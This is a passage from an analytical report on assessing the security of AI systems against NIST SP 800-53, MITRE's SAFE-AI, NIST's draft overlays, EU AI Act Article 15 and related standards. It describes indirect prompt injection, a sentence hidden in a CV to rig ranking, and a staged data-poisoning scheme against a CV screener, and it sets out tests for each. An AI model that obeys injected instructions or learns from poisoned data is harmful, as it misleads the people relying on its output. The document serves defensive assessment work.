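NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers threats from hostile attacks to natural disasters. NIST considers both a control's functionality (how strong the safeguard is) and its assurance (how much confidence anyone can have in it). A control's identifier starts with two letters for its family, such as AC for access control. A number in brackets at the end marks an enhancement, which adds to the base control. NIST also sorts systems into low, moderate and high impact by the harm a breach would do, and gives each level a starting set of controls, called a baseline.

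Everything the broker built has a rough counterpart in the catalogue. The baselines below are the ones Kressel and colleagues list.

| The broker's safeguard | Nearest SP 800-53 control | Baselines that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that screens emails and documents | SI-10, Information Input Validation | Moderate and high |
| Mail service that delivers only to company addresses | AC-04, Information Flow Enforcement | Moderate and high |
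| Staff member opens and sends each outside draft | AC-04(09), Human Reviews | None |
| Invented customers whose reference numbers trigger an alert | SI-20, Tainting | None |
| Skilled tester's five-day attack | CA-08, Penetration Testing | High only |

An agency that met only the moderate baseline would have the first two safeguards in some form, but it would not have to test the assistant by attacking it.

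In ordinary software, input validation means checking, for example, that a date field contains a date. An assessor could in good faith mark SI-10, the input validation control, as satisfied because the login page rejects malformed input, without considering instructions hidden in an email. Kressel and colleagues wrote their guide largely because assessors who learned their criteria on conventional systems may overlook threats that only AI systems face.

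### Forty threats and four elements

SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements. The environment is the infrastructure, network, computing power and storage. The platform is the operating system, application software and AI software. The model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, and the data is what the developers used to train and tune the model. Kressel and colleagues regard the four as a complete set, so an agency has to address every risk in at least one of them.

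The main table has a row for each threat. Each row describes the concern and gives the relevant controls for each element, the residual risk, and a related identifier, nearly always from ATLAS. In the row for "loss of models", the concern is that an attacker destroys or corrupts a model, and the main defence is access control, especially over who can write to the model's files.

| Element | Controls listed for "loss of models" |
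|---|---|
| Environment | AC-03 Access Enforcement; AC-06 Least Privilege; CM-07 Least Functionality; SC-37 Out-of-band Channels |
| Platform | AC-03; AC-05 Separation of Duties; AC-06; AU-02 Event Logging; CM-05 Access Restrictions for Change |
| Model | The five platform controls; AU-03 Content of Audit Records; CM-07; SC-24 Fail in a Known State; SI-20 Tainting |
| Data | AC-06 |

An agency that runs a fraud detector on its own servers might apply the row as follows. In the environment, only two named accounts can write to the folder that holds the model, and the server runs no services it doesn't need. On the platform, the person who trains a new version can't also release it, and the software logs every release. For the model, the log records who replaced the file and when, and if the file won't load, the detector sends claims to a human instead of approving them. For the data, only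 the training process can change the training set.

Dividing the system into elements is useful here because AC-06 appears in all four rows and covers a different list of permissions in each. An assessor who asked only once whether the system "uses least privilege" would probably get an answer that covered the servers but not the training set.

The row also has gaps. It omits CP-09 (System Backup), the obvious remedy for a deleted model, which Kressel and colleagues put under a separate threat, "backup capability limitations". They warn in the residual risk entry that corruption could go undetected, yet the row omits SI-07, the control for checking integrity, which they list elsewhere. A team can easily test an integrity check by changing one byte in a copy of the model and seeing whether the system refuses to load it. The row does include SI-20 (tainting), which helps an organisation find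 out that someone has stolen a model but is of little use when someone has deleted it. A team that worked from this row alone would miss two inexpensive safeguards and adopt an irrelevant one, so it's better to read neighbouring rows together.

The row for indirect prompt injection, the attack the broker faced, lists six controls, all in the platform column: least privilege, audit record review, access restrictions for change, malicious code protection, system monitoring and input validation. The data column is empty, perhaps because SAFE-AI defines data as training and tuning data, which doesn't clearly cover the emails and shared documents that an assistant reads while it works. AC-04, the nearest match for the broker's rule on outgoing mail, is listed under "sensitive information disclosure" instead.

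According to the residual risk entry in this row, injected prompts can come from any source the agency doesn't control, so "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be", and nobody can inspect a model's logic the way a reviewer inspects ordinary code.

Kressel and colleagues then list 100 controls that an agency should include in the security plan for an AI system. According to their baseline column, 78 are already in the moderate baseline. For a moderate-impact system, then, SAFE-AI mostly adds reasons to re-examine safeguards the agency should already have. The agency would have to find new money for the other 22, which include penetration testing, tainting, human review of information flows, and provenance (records of where components came from).

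### Loose links to ATLAS

The identifiers in the last column should connect each control to a test, since each identifier leads to a description of how an attack works. Those for cost harvesting, data poisoning and prompt injection lead directly to an ATLAS technique with the same or nearly the same name, but others are less helpful.

| Threat in SAFE-AI | ATLAS technique cited | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
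| Configuration errors | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | Scanning is one way to find an error, and many errors don't show up in a scan |
| Sensitive information disclosure | External Harms (AML.T0048) | ATLAS had a closer entry, LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) |
| Denial of service | Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | ATLAS had a closer entry, Denial of ML Service (AML.T0029) |
| AI bias | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | The row also covers bias that no attacker caused |
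| Power supply attacks | Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | ATLAS files this under ways to reach a model, and cutting the power doesn't reach it |

In the row on configuration errors, the description is a much better guide for testers than the identifier. A tester who followed the identifier would scan the agency's network from outside and might find a server that should not be public. But the scan would miss a serious configuration error such as an administrator setting the document search to ignore each person's access rights. The description explains that AI systems join several components with separate settings and that mistakes arise where they interact, so a tester who read only the description would know to check those interactions.

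Kressel and colleagues offer the identifiers "for reference" and never call them a test plan, so anyone who uses them as one is partly at fault. The table also shows signs of its origins in work MITRE did under a government contract. The row on evading a model gives the example of forms that go straight through without an "IRS gatekeeper", and the row on content manipulation names a Google product for reading documents. Those rows suit a tax office that processes scanned forms, but other agencies will have to adapt them.

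SAFE-AI is also out of date. It reproduces the 52 techniques in ATLAS as it stood around the end of 2024, and its threats cite 25 of them, so it predates the agent techniques that MITRE added in September 2025. It has rows for "excessive agency" and "insecure plugin design", but none for poisoning an agent's memory. Those two rows cite AML.T0053 under its old name, LLM Plugin Compromise.

### Questions with blanks

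The longest part of SAFE-AI is an appendix of interview questions for the system's owner. It lists questions and expected answers for each of the 100 controls, and the questions usually differ by element. Most of the expected answers are sentences with blanks to fill in.

In a representative example, AC-03 (Access Enforcement), the assessor asks a general question about access and then asks, "how is access approved to the LLM chat to mitigate direct prompt injections?" The expected answer rewords the question as a statement and leaves a blank for the method.

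An agency could complete the statement with "single sign-on", "a form signed by the supervisor" or "everyone in the department gets it automatically". All three could be true, and an assessor who has only the template has no grounds to reject any of them. A good assessor would object to the last one, but on the basis of a personal standard that a colleague might not share. That leaves the agency with the same kind of dispute as whether "Winter2026!" is a strong password.

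The question's deeper fault is that it asks about approval, which controls only who may enter prompts. A direct prompt injection comes from the person entering the prompt, and approval doesn't limit what an approved user, or someone with that user's stolen password, can get the model to do. The same question also appears under the data element, where it makes no sense because users don't enter prompts into training data. It seems to have been copied across the columns.

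Access enforcement can still do something about direct injection. It can ensure that a user who fools the model gets nothing that the user couldn't have opened anyway. Suppose a benefits agency runs a chat assistant that looks up case files. The AC-03 question then becomes a control test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Precondition | A copy of the live system with 40 invented case files; one account approved for the chat and assigned to 20 of the files; one account with no approval |
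| Input, chat access | Each account tries to open a chat through the web page, the mobile app and a direct call to the server |
| Input, file access | The tester bypasses the model and requests all 40 files from the file service, exactly as the assistant would during the approved user's session |
| Violation | The unapproved account opens a chat, or the file service returns an unassigned file |
| Pass criterion | The approved account gets in by all three routes and the other by none; the service returns the 20 assigned files and no others |
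| Evidence | Every request and response, the permission settings, version numbers and date |
| Retest when | The chat, the file service or the way staff get permissions changes |

Leaving out the model simulates the worst case, in which a user can make it request anything. The test would catch a design in which the assistant fetches files for every user through its own powerful account. Such a system could truthfully be described as using "single sign-on", yet any clerk could read every file in it. As with the broker's mail service, one trial per request is enough.

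The test doesn't show whether a user can make the model write something abusive or reveal its instructions. Testing for those failures requires repeated trials, like the broker's 300 messages.

Rewriting controls this way is an established idea in federal security. Dempsey, Eavy and Moore (2017) described a NIST method for automating the assessment of most SP 800-53 controls. The method splits each control into smaller statements, groups them by purpose, and defines "defect checks" that a program can run. NIST's later revision includes a process for developing the tests, based on the difference between a system's desired and actual states.

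Those two terms suggest a better use for SAFE-AI's questions. Under AC-06, an assessor asks what permissions each plugin has (a plugin is an add-on that lets a model use another service). The expected answer is a list, which describes a desired state. A tester can use each plugin's credentials to try everything on the list and many things that aren't, then compare the results with the list. The useful blanks are the ones that take a list, a number or a date, because a "method" gives the tester nothing to compare with the system.

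A minority of the expected answers already contain requirements specific enough that an agency could fail them. For example, logs of access to models must include at least the time, the person and the action; someone from the internal team must escort maintenance staff; and AI data must stay within the legal jurisdiction of the United States. To detect a poisoned model, the answer under SI-04 is to have people build a test set with known correct answers, compare the model's results with it, and trace the source of any deviation. It lacks only a threshold for how large a deviation should cause alarm.

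### The case for interviewing

Kressel and colleagues call the interview questions supplemental, so it would be unfair to judge them as a replacement for testing. An assessor still has the procedures in SP 800-53A, and the list of 100 includes penetration testing. But the test entries in SP 800-53A supply no inputs, and SAFE-AI rewrites only the interview questions for AI.

The strongest reason for this approach is that agencies can use it immediately. Kressel and colleagues leave four of the framework's seven steps and the format of the final report unchanged, so an assessment team can add the questions to next month's plan without new tools or a new contract. If staff can't say how the agency scans for indirect prompt injections, the team has quickly found a likely weakness.

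There is also demand for this approach. In March 2026, companies and research groups answered a NIST request for comments on securing AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks, including SP 800-53, rather than build a new regime. Amazon and Microsoft both took this position. They sell cloud services to the government and have already paid to comply with the existing rules, so they have a commercial reason to prefer them. That doesn't make their position wrong, and an agency with hundreds of systems has the same reason to prefer the existing rules.

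Some controls are also hard to test in practice. SR-08 covers agreements under which suppliers tell the agency when someone has compromised them, but a tester can't stage a break-in at a supplier to check whether it reports it. AT-03 covers training for the people who build and maintain the system, and PM-12 covers a programme for detecting malicious insiders. For these controls, reading the contract or course material and asking people what they would do provides about the best evidence available.

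Kressel and colleagues point out that an agency using an outside AI service usually shares each control with the provider and has to establish which part each is responsible for. The agency can test its own part, but unless the contract gives it a right to test the provider's part, it often has to rely on the provider's documents and answers to questions.

None of this applies to the AC-03 question, which is about a mechanism on the agency's own systems that a tester could test in a morning. A sensible rule would be to accept an interview as the main evidence only when the assessor can explain in writing why a test is impossible.

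### How NIST builds an overlay

Kressel and colleagues complained that NIST had not yet published guidance on securing AI systems. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper for such guidance, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay adjusts the control catalogue for a particular situation. It can add controls, change their wording, fill in organisation-defined parameters or expand the explanatory discussion.

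The annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January shows the method in the most detail. It covers predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. Its two worked examples are a model that uses sensor data to predict when machines will need maintenance and a model that screens job applicants' CVs. NIST builds the overlay in three steps.

1. It takes the attacks and mitigations in its own taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), and maps them to SP 800-53 controls.
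2. It identifies the controls that it can assume the organisation already has, because they are in the moderate baseline.
3. It tailors the selected controls to the setting.

The taxonomy gives each attack an identifier of the form NISTAML.011. These identifiers are easily mistaken for ATLAS identifiers but are unrelated to them. For example, AML.T0011 in ATLAS is User Execution. The outline gives the NIST identifiers without names, so a reader needs the taxonomy to look them up.

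The assumption in the second step keeps the overlay short, but it also makes the overlay an incomplete list of what an AI system needs. An overlay may even include an enhancement without its base control, because NIST assumes the base control is already in place. A small office with a low-impact system, or a company outside government that has never adopted a baseline, would be refining controls it doesn't have. NIST asked reviewers specifically about the moderate baseline and said it would revisit the assumption.

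The entry for AC-06, Least Privilege, is one of eleven worked examples. It places the control in the moderate baseline, applies it continuously through the system's life, and lists NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013 as the relevant attacks. The tailoring is a paragraph of discussion, under which an organisation should identify the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines (the automated sequences that train and run models), and count AI agents among the identities that need limits. It should also consider "unique, non-shared identities" for training pipelines, the services that run the model and the agents that monitor it, and should restrict each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

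A tester can build several checks from that last sentence. For the CV-screening model, the tester would log in with the account that runs the model and try to read the training data, overwrite the model file and open the payroll database. The control passes if the account can do what is on its list and nothing else. If several services share one identity, the tester can't attribute an action in the log to any one of them, which is also a finding. An agency could use SAFE-AI's questions on the same control to list the account's permissions, and NIST's discussion, which describes good permissions, to judge them.

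But the paragraph is guidance. The outline's summary table separates changes to a control's requirement, parameters and discussion. All eleven examples change the discussion, one also fills in a parameter, and none changes a requirement. An agency could read the AC-06 discussion, decide to keep its shared accounts, and still have "considered" the matter.

The one parameter is in RA-05, which covers vulnerability scanning. NIST recommends scanning when the system goes into service, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk. The first two triggers improve on a blank parameter and resemble the retest conditions in the broker's record. However, NIST does not specify the interval or define "significant", although a nearby entry warns that even minor configuration changes could considerably alter a predictive model's behaviour.

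SA-15(01), Quality Metrics, comes closest to setting a pass criterion. According to its discussion, organisations can use metrics as benchmarks for how well a model withstands known types of attack, and shouldn't expect to deploy a model that fails its own metrics. NIST leaves the agency to choose the attacks and the thresholds. An agency could make the control testable by writing, for example, "the screening model must change its decision on no more than 2% of CVs when an applicant adds invisible keywords".

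Some of the links in the outline need work, as SAFE-AI's do. The entry on detecting denial-of-service attacks cites only NISTAML.031, which the entry on preventing exfiltration also cites. The link could be justified because stealing a model through its public interface takes many queries, and monitoring for floods of queries might reveal the theft. But the discussion doesn't make that argument, and a tester who started from the identifier might test for theft and never overload the system. The outline was a draft for comment, with 48 more candidate controls listed but not yet written, so links like this should be fixed in a public draft.

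### Five volumes and no public draft

NIST plans an introduction and four overlays, all in its series of interagency reports.

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly and in groups |

The broker's assistant, or a federal equivalent, would need volumes B and D. Neither has an outline comparable to the January one, so the published material has no entry on an assistant that reads hostile email. For volume C, NIST intends, if it has the resources, to map SP 800-53 to its existing guidance on secure development and on preventing the misuse of powerful models.

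The January timetable scheduled public drafts of the first two volumes by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, and final versions of the whole series in 2027. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, the NIST manager who co-wrote the assessment guide containing the password example, told a conference that she expected a related profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for AI "sometime this summer". Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that the profile's release depended on agency approval.

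NIST has missed its date for the overlays. At the beginning of December 2026, the project page listed no public draft of any volume, and its latest document was still the January outline.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS, following an executive order of 29 September that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST left earlier documents as they were, so anyone searching for this material has to try both names. SI was already the catalogue's prefix for the System and Information Integrity family, which includes input validation and monitoring, so "SI controls" can now mean either that family or the whole overlay.

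Even the finished overlays will be optional. NIST says organisations are free to borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to them. An agency head or a contract could still make an overlay compulsory, and it would then matter a great deal whether the overlay changes a requirement or only adds a paragraph of discussion. Until then, a federal team with an email assistant can use SAFE-AI's rows on prompt injection and the general procedures in SP 800-53A, but it has to write the test itself.

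## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty and the standards that interpret it

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Unlike NIST's overlays, the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the Act are compulsory for some AI systems.

The duty covers high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. It consists of systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The broker's email assistant is probably not high-risk. A model that screens job applicants' CVs, one of the two examples in NIST's outline, is high-risk because recruitment is a listed use.

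The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle.

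Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 adds that the instructions must give the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, but it prescribes no metric. The instructions for a CV screener may therefore report "91% agreement with expert recruiters" under accuracy and give only the name of a test under security.

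Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 concerns attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes non-adversarial from adversarial causes of unintended output. If applicants start to describe their jobs in new words and the screener ranks them badly, paragraph 4 applies because nobody has attacked it. If an applicant hides keywords in white text to get a better rank, paragraph 5 applies.

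The first sentence of paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The second requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The third requires, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" the kinds of attack it lists. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, prints this third sentence with the Act's definitions.

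### Matching the named attacks to the catalogues

The list of attacks is the most specific part of the article. Paragraph 5 cites neither ATLAS nor OWASP, but most of its terms have a close equivalent in at least one of them.

| Attack named in paragraph 5 | Nearest ATLAS techniques | Nearest OWASP categories (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | LLM05 Data and model poisoning |
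| Model poisoning, through pre-trained components | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018); AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | LLM04 Supply chain; LLM05 |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043); Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | LLM01 Prompt injection, for language models only |
| Confidentiality attacks | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024); LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure; LLM08 Hidden context exposure |
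| Model flaws | None | No single category |

The OWASP column is weak on evasion because the Top 10 covers applications built on language models. The list has no entry for the most obvious threat to a CV screener built on an older kind of classifier, so the screener's provider would have to rely on ATLAS.

"Model flaws" doesn't correspond to a specific entry in either catalogue. ATLAS has no entries for weaknesses, and a flaw in a model could contribute to almost any of OWASP's ten categories. A tester therefore has to decide which flaws to look for before testing.

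The paragraph does not mention prompt injection. A CV containing the hidden sentence "rank this applicant first" is arguably an input designed to make the model err, which would put it under evasion, but a provider could dispute that.

### The words that stay open

Suppose the provider retrains its CV screener every quarter on 40,000 records of which applicants the recruiters shortlisted. A recruitment agency sends in strong fake CVs that all mention the same obscure training course. Recruiters shortlist them, and the next version of the model learns to favour the course. The agency then adds it to the CVs of its weak candidates. This is data poisoning, and the provider can build a safeguard against it for each of the five verbs in paragraph 5.

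| Verb | A possible measure | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Only applicants who came to an interview enter the training data | Submit 50 invented applicants and check that none enters |
| Detect | A program flags any phrase whose link with shortlisting rises sharply in one quarter | Plant such a phrase in a copy of the data and look for the flag |
| Respond | A flag blocks the release of the new model | Raise a flag and try to release |
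| Resolve | The team can retrain on the last clean quarter's data | Do so, and compare the decisions with archived ones |
| Control for | One agency's applicants can fill at most a fifth of a shortlist | Give one agency's invented applicants top scores and count them |

Four of the five tests check ordinary software, like the test of the broker's mail service. The result of the detection test depends on how many poisoned records the tester plants. The program will probably catch 2,000 and may well miss 20. Someone has to decide how determined an attacker the system should withstand, and the Act's only guidance is that the measures must be "appropriate".

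The same word also applies to how much damage is tolerable. To measure the damage, the provider can plant 200 poisoned records, switch off the detection program, retrain, and see how often the new model shortlists weak CVs that mention the course. Models trained on identical data can differ slightly, so the provider should train several with the poison and several without. Suppose the clean models shortlist 4% of those CVs and the poisoned ones 9%. Article 15 sets no limit for judging whether that increase of five percentage points is too large.

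The phrase "where appropriate" lets a provider leave a measure out. A provider that never retrains its model has a good reason to skip the quarterly check for suspicious phrases, but another may skip it because it's expensive, and the wording doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases.

"Resilient" more plausibly means that a system limits the damage from an attack and recovers than that no attack succeeds. The paragraph also lists responding to and resolving attacks, which would be unnecessary if every attack failed. The last three rows of the table would show whether a system limits damage and recovers. Under the stricter reading, few systems built on language models would be legal for high-risk uses, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested.

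It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. An applicant has permission to send a CV but not to rig the ranking, so the sensible reading of "unauthorised" is lacking permission for the alteration. That reading still leaves out a recruiter who works for the provider's customer and shortlists friends to train the model to favour them, because a recruiter with a valid login is hardly a third party.

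The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, don't make its cybersecurity duty more specific. The recital on cybersecurity, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, refers to "suitable measures" that ensure a level of security "appropriate to the risks".

One way to avoid interpreting these words is to check for paperwork. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns that article of the Act into yes-or-no items, one of which is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. Such a list is quick to use and will expose a provider that has done nothing. But a provider could answer yes to that item whatever its test results, including both the provider whose poisoned model shortlisted 9% of the weak CVs and one whose model shortlisted 90%.

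### Why a standard can settle them

The EU usually leaves such words open on purpose. Its product laws state essential requirements in general terms, and technical committees supply the detail in harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from the European standards bodies, and for the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards institutes of 34 countries. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes a draft, which the national institutes comment and vote on in a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows, and CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

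That citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows the cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why the standard wasn't enough. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use it has to make its own case that its security is "appropriate". Most companies will prefer to follow the standard, so its interpretation of "appropriate" will in practice become the usual one, although a court can still overrule it.

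For recruitment systems and most other listed uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, with no outside assessor. If the standard leaves the pass criterion to the provider, the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and grades the result. An authority may examine the file later, but the system will already be on the market.

### The draft standard, prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is the draft standard meant to interpret paragraph 5, and it follows the paragraph's structure closely. Clause 10 covers the five kinds of attack in turn, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each one. A provider would fill in something like the poisoning table above once for each kind of attack.

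The draft's definitions already clarify some of the Act's open wording. The draft defines a "control" as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning in security, and it clarifies what "control for" adds to the other four verbs. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while it runs, although the Act mentions only the training data set. A customer's letter planted in the broker's shared documents could therefore count as data poisoning if the assistant were high-risk. Confidentiality attacks include extracting a system prompt.

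The draft also covers prompt injection, though a little awkwardly. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", such as noise added to a photograph, which is hard to apply to a whole sentence hidden in a CV. Its broader definition of model evasion would cover the sentence. The draft separately defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and clause 10 includes a section on threats to generative models. That section takes up about a page, compared with roughly two pages for each of the older attacks.

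Clause 11 covers testing, with headings for red-team exercises and for poisoning resistance, adversarial, confidentiality and model exploitation testing. Another heading covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. Results from CAISI and from Nasr and colleagues suggest that these assumptions can matter more than the number of trials. The draft also covers when in a system's life to test.

According to the scope statement, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the heading for acceptance criteria shares one page with four other headings. That is enough space for a rule on how providers should set their own thresholds, but hardly enough for thresholds covering five kinds of attack on systems ranging from CV screeners to medical devices. The third of the draft's four guiding principles also gives providers discretion. Where a technique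 is not "reasonably attainable", they can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

There are good reasons to leave the numbers out. A 1% limit that suits a CV screener could be reckless for a device that controls an insulin pump, and any fixed figure would be out of date within a year or two. But without numbers, two companies selling nearly identical CV screeners could set limits of 1% and 10%, document both properly, and both claim the presumption. A standard could avoid this without choosing a universal number, for example by requiring every provider to publish its threshold, the attacker it assumed and the number of trials, so that customers could compare them.

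The threshold may also depend on prEN 18228, a companion draft that covers the provider's overall risk management process. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, sets up no such process of its own, and its findings feed into the overall one. prEN 18228 is further behind, since DIN, the German standards institute, took public comments on it until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), compared with 15 July for the cybersecurity draft (DIN, 2026).

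The draft also uses two definitions of risk. The one from the AI Act combines the probability and severity of harm, while the one adapted from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act concerns loss or disruption from an incident. For example, if a competitor copies the CV screener by querying it, the provider loses money but no applicant is worse off. The level of protection that is "appropriate to the risks" therefore depends on which definition the provider uses.

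### What the presumption would leave out

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for what it covers, and prEN 18282 covers only security problems specific to AI. Conventional security remains the provider's responsibility under other standards. Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's password and replaces the CV screener's model file with an altered one. The first sentence of paragraph 5 applies, because a third party has changed the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. But the stolen password is a conventional security problem, so a provider that met every clause of prEN 18282 could still breach that paragraph if it had no effective access control.

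Going through SAFE-AI's four elements would expose this gap, since the standard is mostly about two of them, the model and the data.

### The timetable

The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* dates the start of the enquiry to 7 May 2026 and expected publication to 12 January 2027. It still lists the document as "not harmonised". If CEN-CENELEC publishes the standard on time and the Commission cites it promptly, providers of recruitment systems will have at most eleven months before their duties begin. Design choices such as how to collect training data are hard to change that late.

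To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that a draft AI standard can skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result in the enquiry (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. The two bodies call this measure exceptional and temporary. If they use it for prEN 18282, a security team that rightly complained in June about vague acceptance criteria might see no change until a second edition, after the duty has begun.

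### The OWASP AI Exchange and ISO/IEC 27090

Much of the thinking behind the draft is available for free in OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a 384-page online guide to AI security that is separate from the Top 10 lists. It covers classifiers and other predictive models as well as language models, so it includes an entry on evasion, which the Top 10 lacks. OWASP says the guide shaped both the draft standard for the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance document on security threats to AI systems.

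That is OWASP's account of its own influence, but the texts support it. OWASP's *General controls*, a chapter of the guide, begins with governance controls that include an AI programme, a security programme extended to AI, and ordinary software engineering practice applied to AI development. Annex B of prEN 18282 recommends an AI management system, good software engineering practice in AI development, and AI considerations in the information security management system. These recommendations match the three controls almost word for word. They were also the easy part to borrow because the annex is informative, meaning that nobody has to follow it to comply.

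prEN 18282 also takes its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from ISO/IEC 27090, which it still referred to as a draft in May 2026. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a company can follow it but can't pass or fail it. Following it also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, except where a cited European standard adopts its content.

The guide groups threats by where they enter a system. It has chapters on attacks through a model's input, attacks during development, and conventional attacks on a running system, followed by one on testing. Each control has a description, an objective, advice on implementation and a list of related standards, many with a note on the gap between the standard and the control. For instance, OWASP judges that ISO/IEC 5338, on the AI lifecycle, fully covers its control on development practice, while a control in ISO/IEC 27002 on documented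 procedures covers it "minimally". These notes save the reader some effort, because most crosswalks record only that two entries are related.

For the poisoned CV screener, a provider would find the threat among the development-time attacks and then take controls from the general chapter. The security programme lists the assets to protect, including training data from external sources, and suggests honeypots, which are fake data stores deliberately exposed so that an intruder reaches them first. The secure development programme adds records of where data came from, and joint version control of code, data and models so that a team can return to an earlier state. Together these measures cover preventing, detecting and resolving. However, a honeypot wouldn't catch the recruitment agency, because it submits CVs through the normal channel and never breaks in.

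The same control advises running security tests before deployment, with data poisoning payloads, prompt injection payloads and adversarial robustness tests, and continuing to validate the model automatically afterwards. The chapter on testing lists threats to test for and tools to use, which gives testers more guidance than Article 15 does. But the control sets no threshold for any attack. Its only numerical targets are for automated testing of ordinary code, for which it gives an industry average of 43% and an often-cited recommendation of 80%.

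OWASP recognises the difficulty. Its guide contrasts laws such as the AI Act, which specify outcomes, with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which specify controls. It advises that companies subject to outcome-based laws need assurance processes to show that they have "sufficiently mitigated" their risks. But "sufficiently" is about as vague as the Act's "appropriate", so it gives the provider of the CV screener little further guidance.

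### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code

A second European standard on AI security is already finished. It began as the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT. DSIT also commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and submitted both documents to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025. In December, after consulting national standards bodies, it upgraded the specification to a full European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025).

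The standard has 13 principles, from training staff to disposing of old models, each divided into numbered provisions. Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations. Ten of the principles cite the OWASP AI Exchange as a reference, and five cite ATLAS. The ATLAS citations all point to its whole list of mitigations rather than to particular techniques, and the principle on testing doesn't cite ATLAS. The references give testers material to read but no specific tests to run.

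The provisions differ greatly in how easily anyone could check them.

| Provision | Requirement | What an assessor could do with the text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developers release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others | Run a test |
| 5.2.5-1 | Developers ensure that everything they release has gone through testing as part of a security assessment | Check documents |
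| 5.1.2-2 | Developers and operators ensure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Neither, without choosing the attacks and a threshold |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the fingerprint. The tester downloads the component, computes its hash and compares it with the published one. This check would detect the intruder's swapped model file, unless the intruder could also change the published hash. It would miss the recruitment agency's poison, because the developer would have computed the hash from an already poisoned model.

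A record that testing took place satisfies the second provision, whatever the test found. A later provision recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills, who would make such a record more credible.

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the nearest equivalent to paragraph 5 of Article 15, and "withstand" is as open to interpretation as "resilient". EN 304 223 contains neither a test nor a document check for the provision. ETSI has left checking to a companion specification on conformance assessment, TS 104 216, which EN 304 223 describes as guidance on evaluating and validating systems against its provisions. The companion was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. To turn the provision into a control test, the companion would have to name classes of attack, state what the attacker knows,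 and fix a threshold or a procedure for setting one. If it only requires evidence that the developer "considered" adversarial attacks, assessors will be left with the kind of fill-in answers that SAFE-AI invites.

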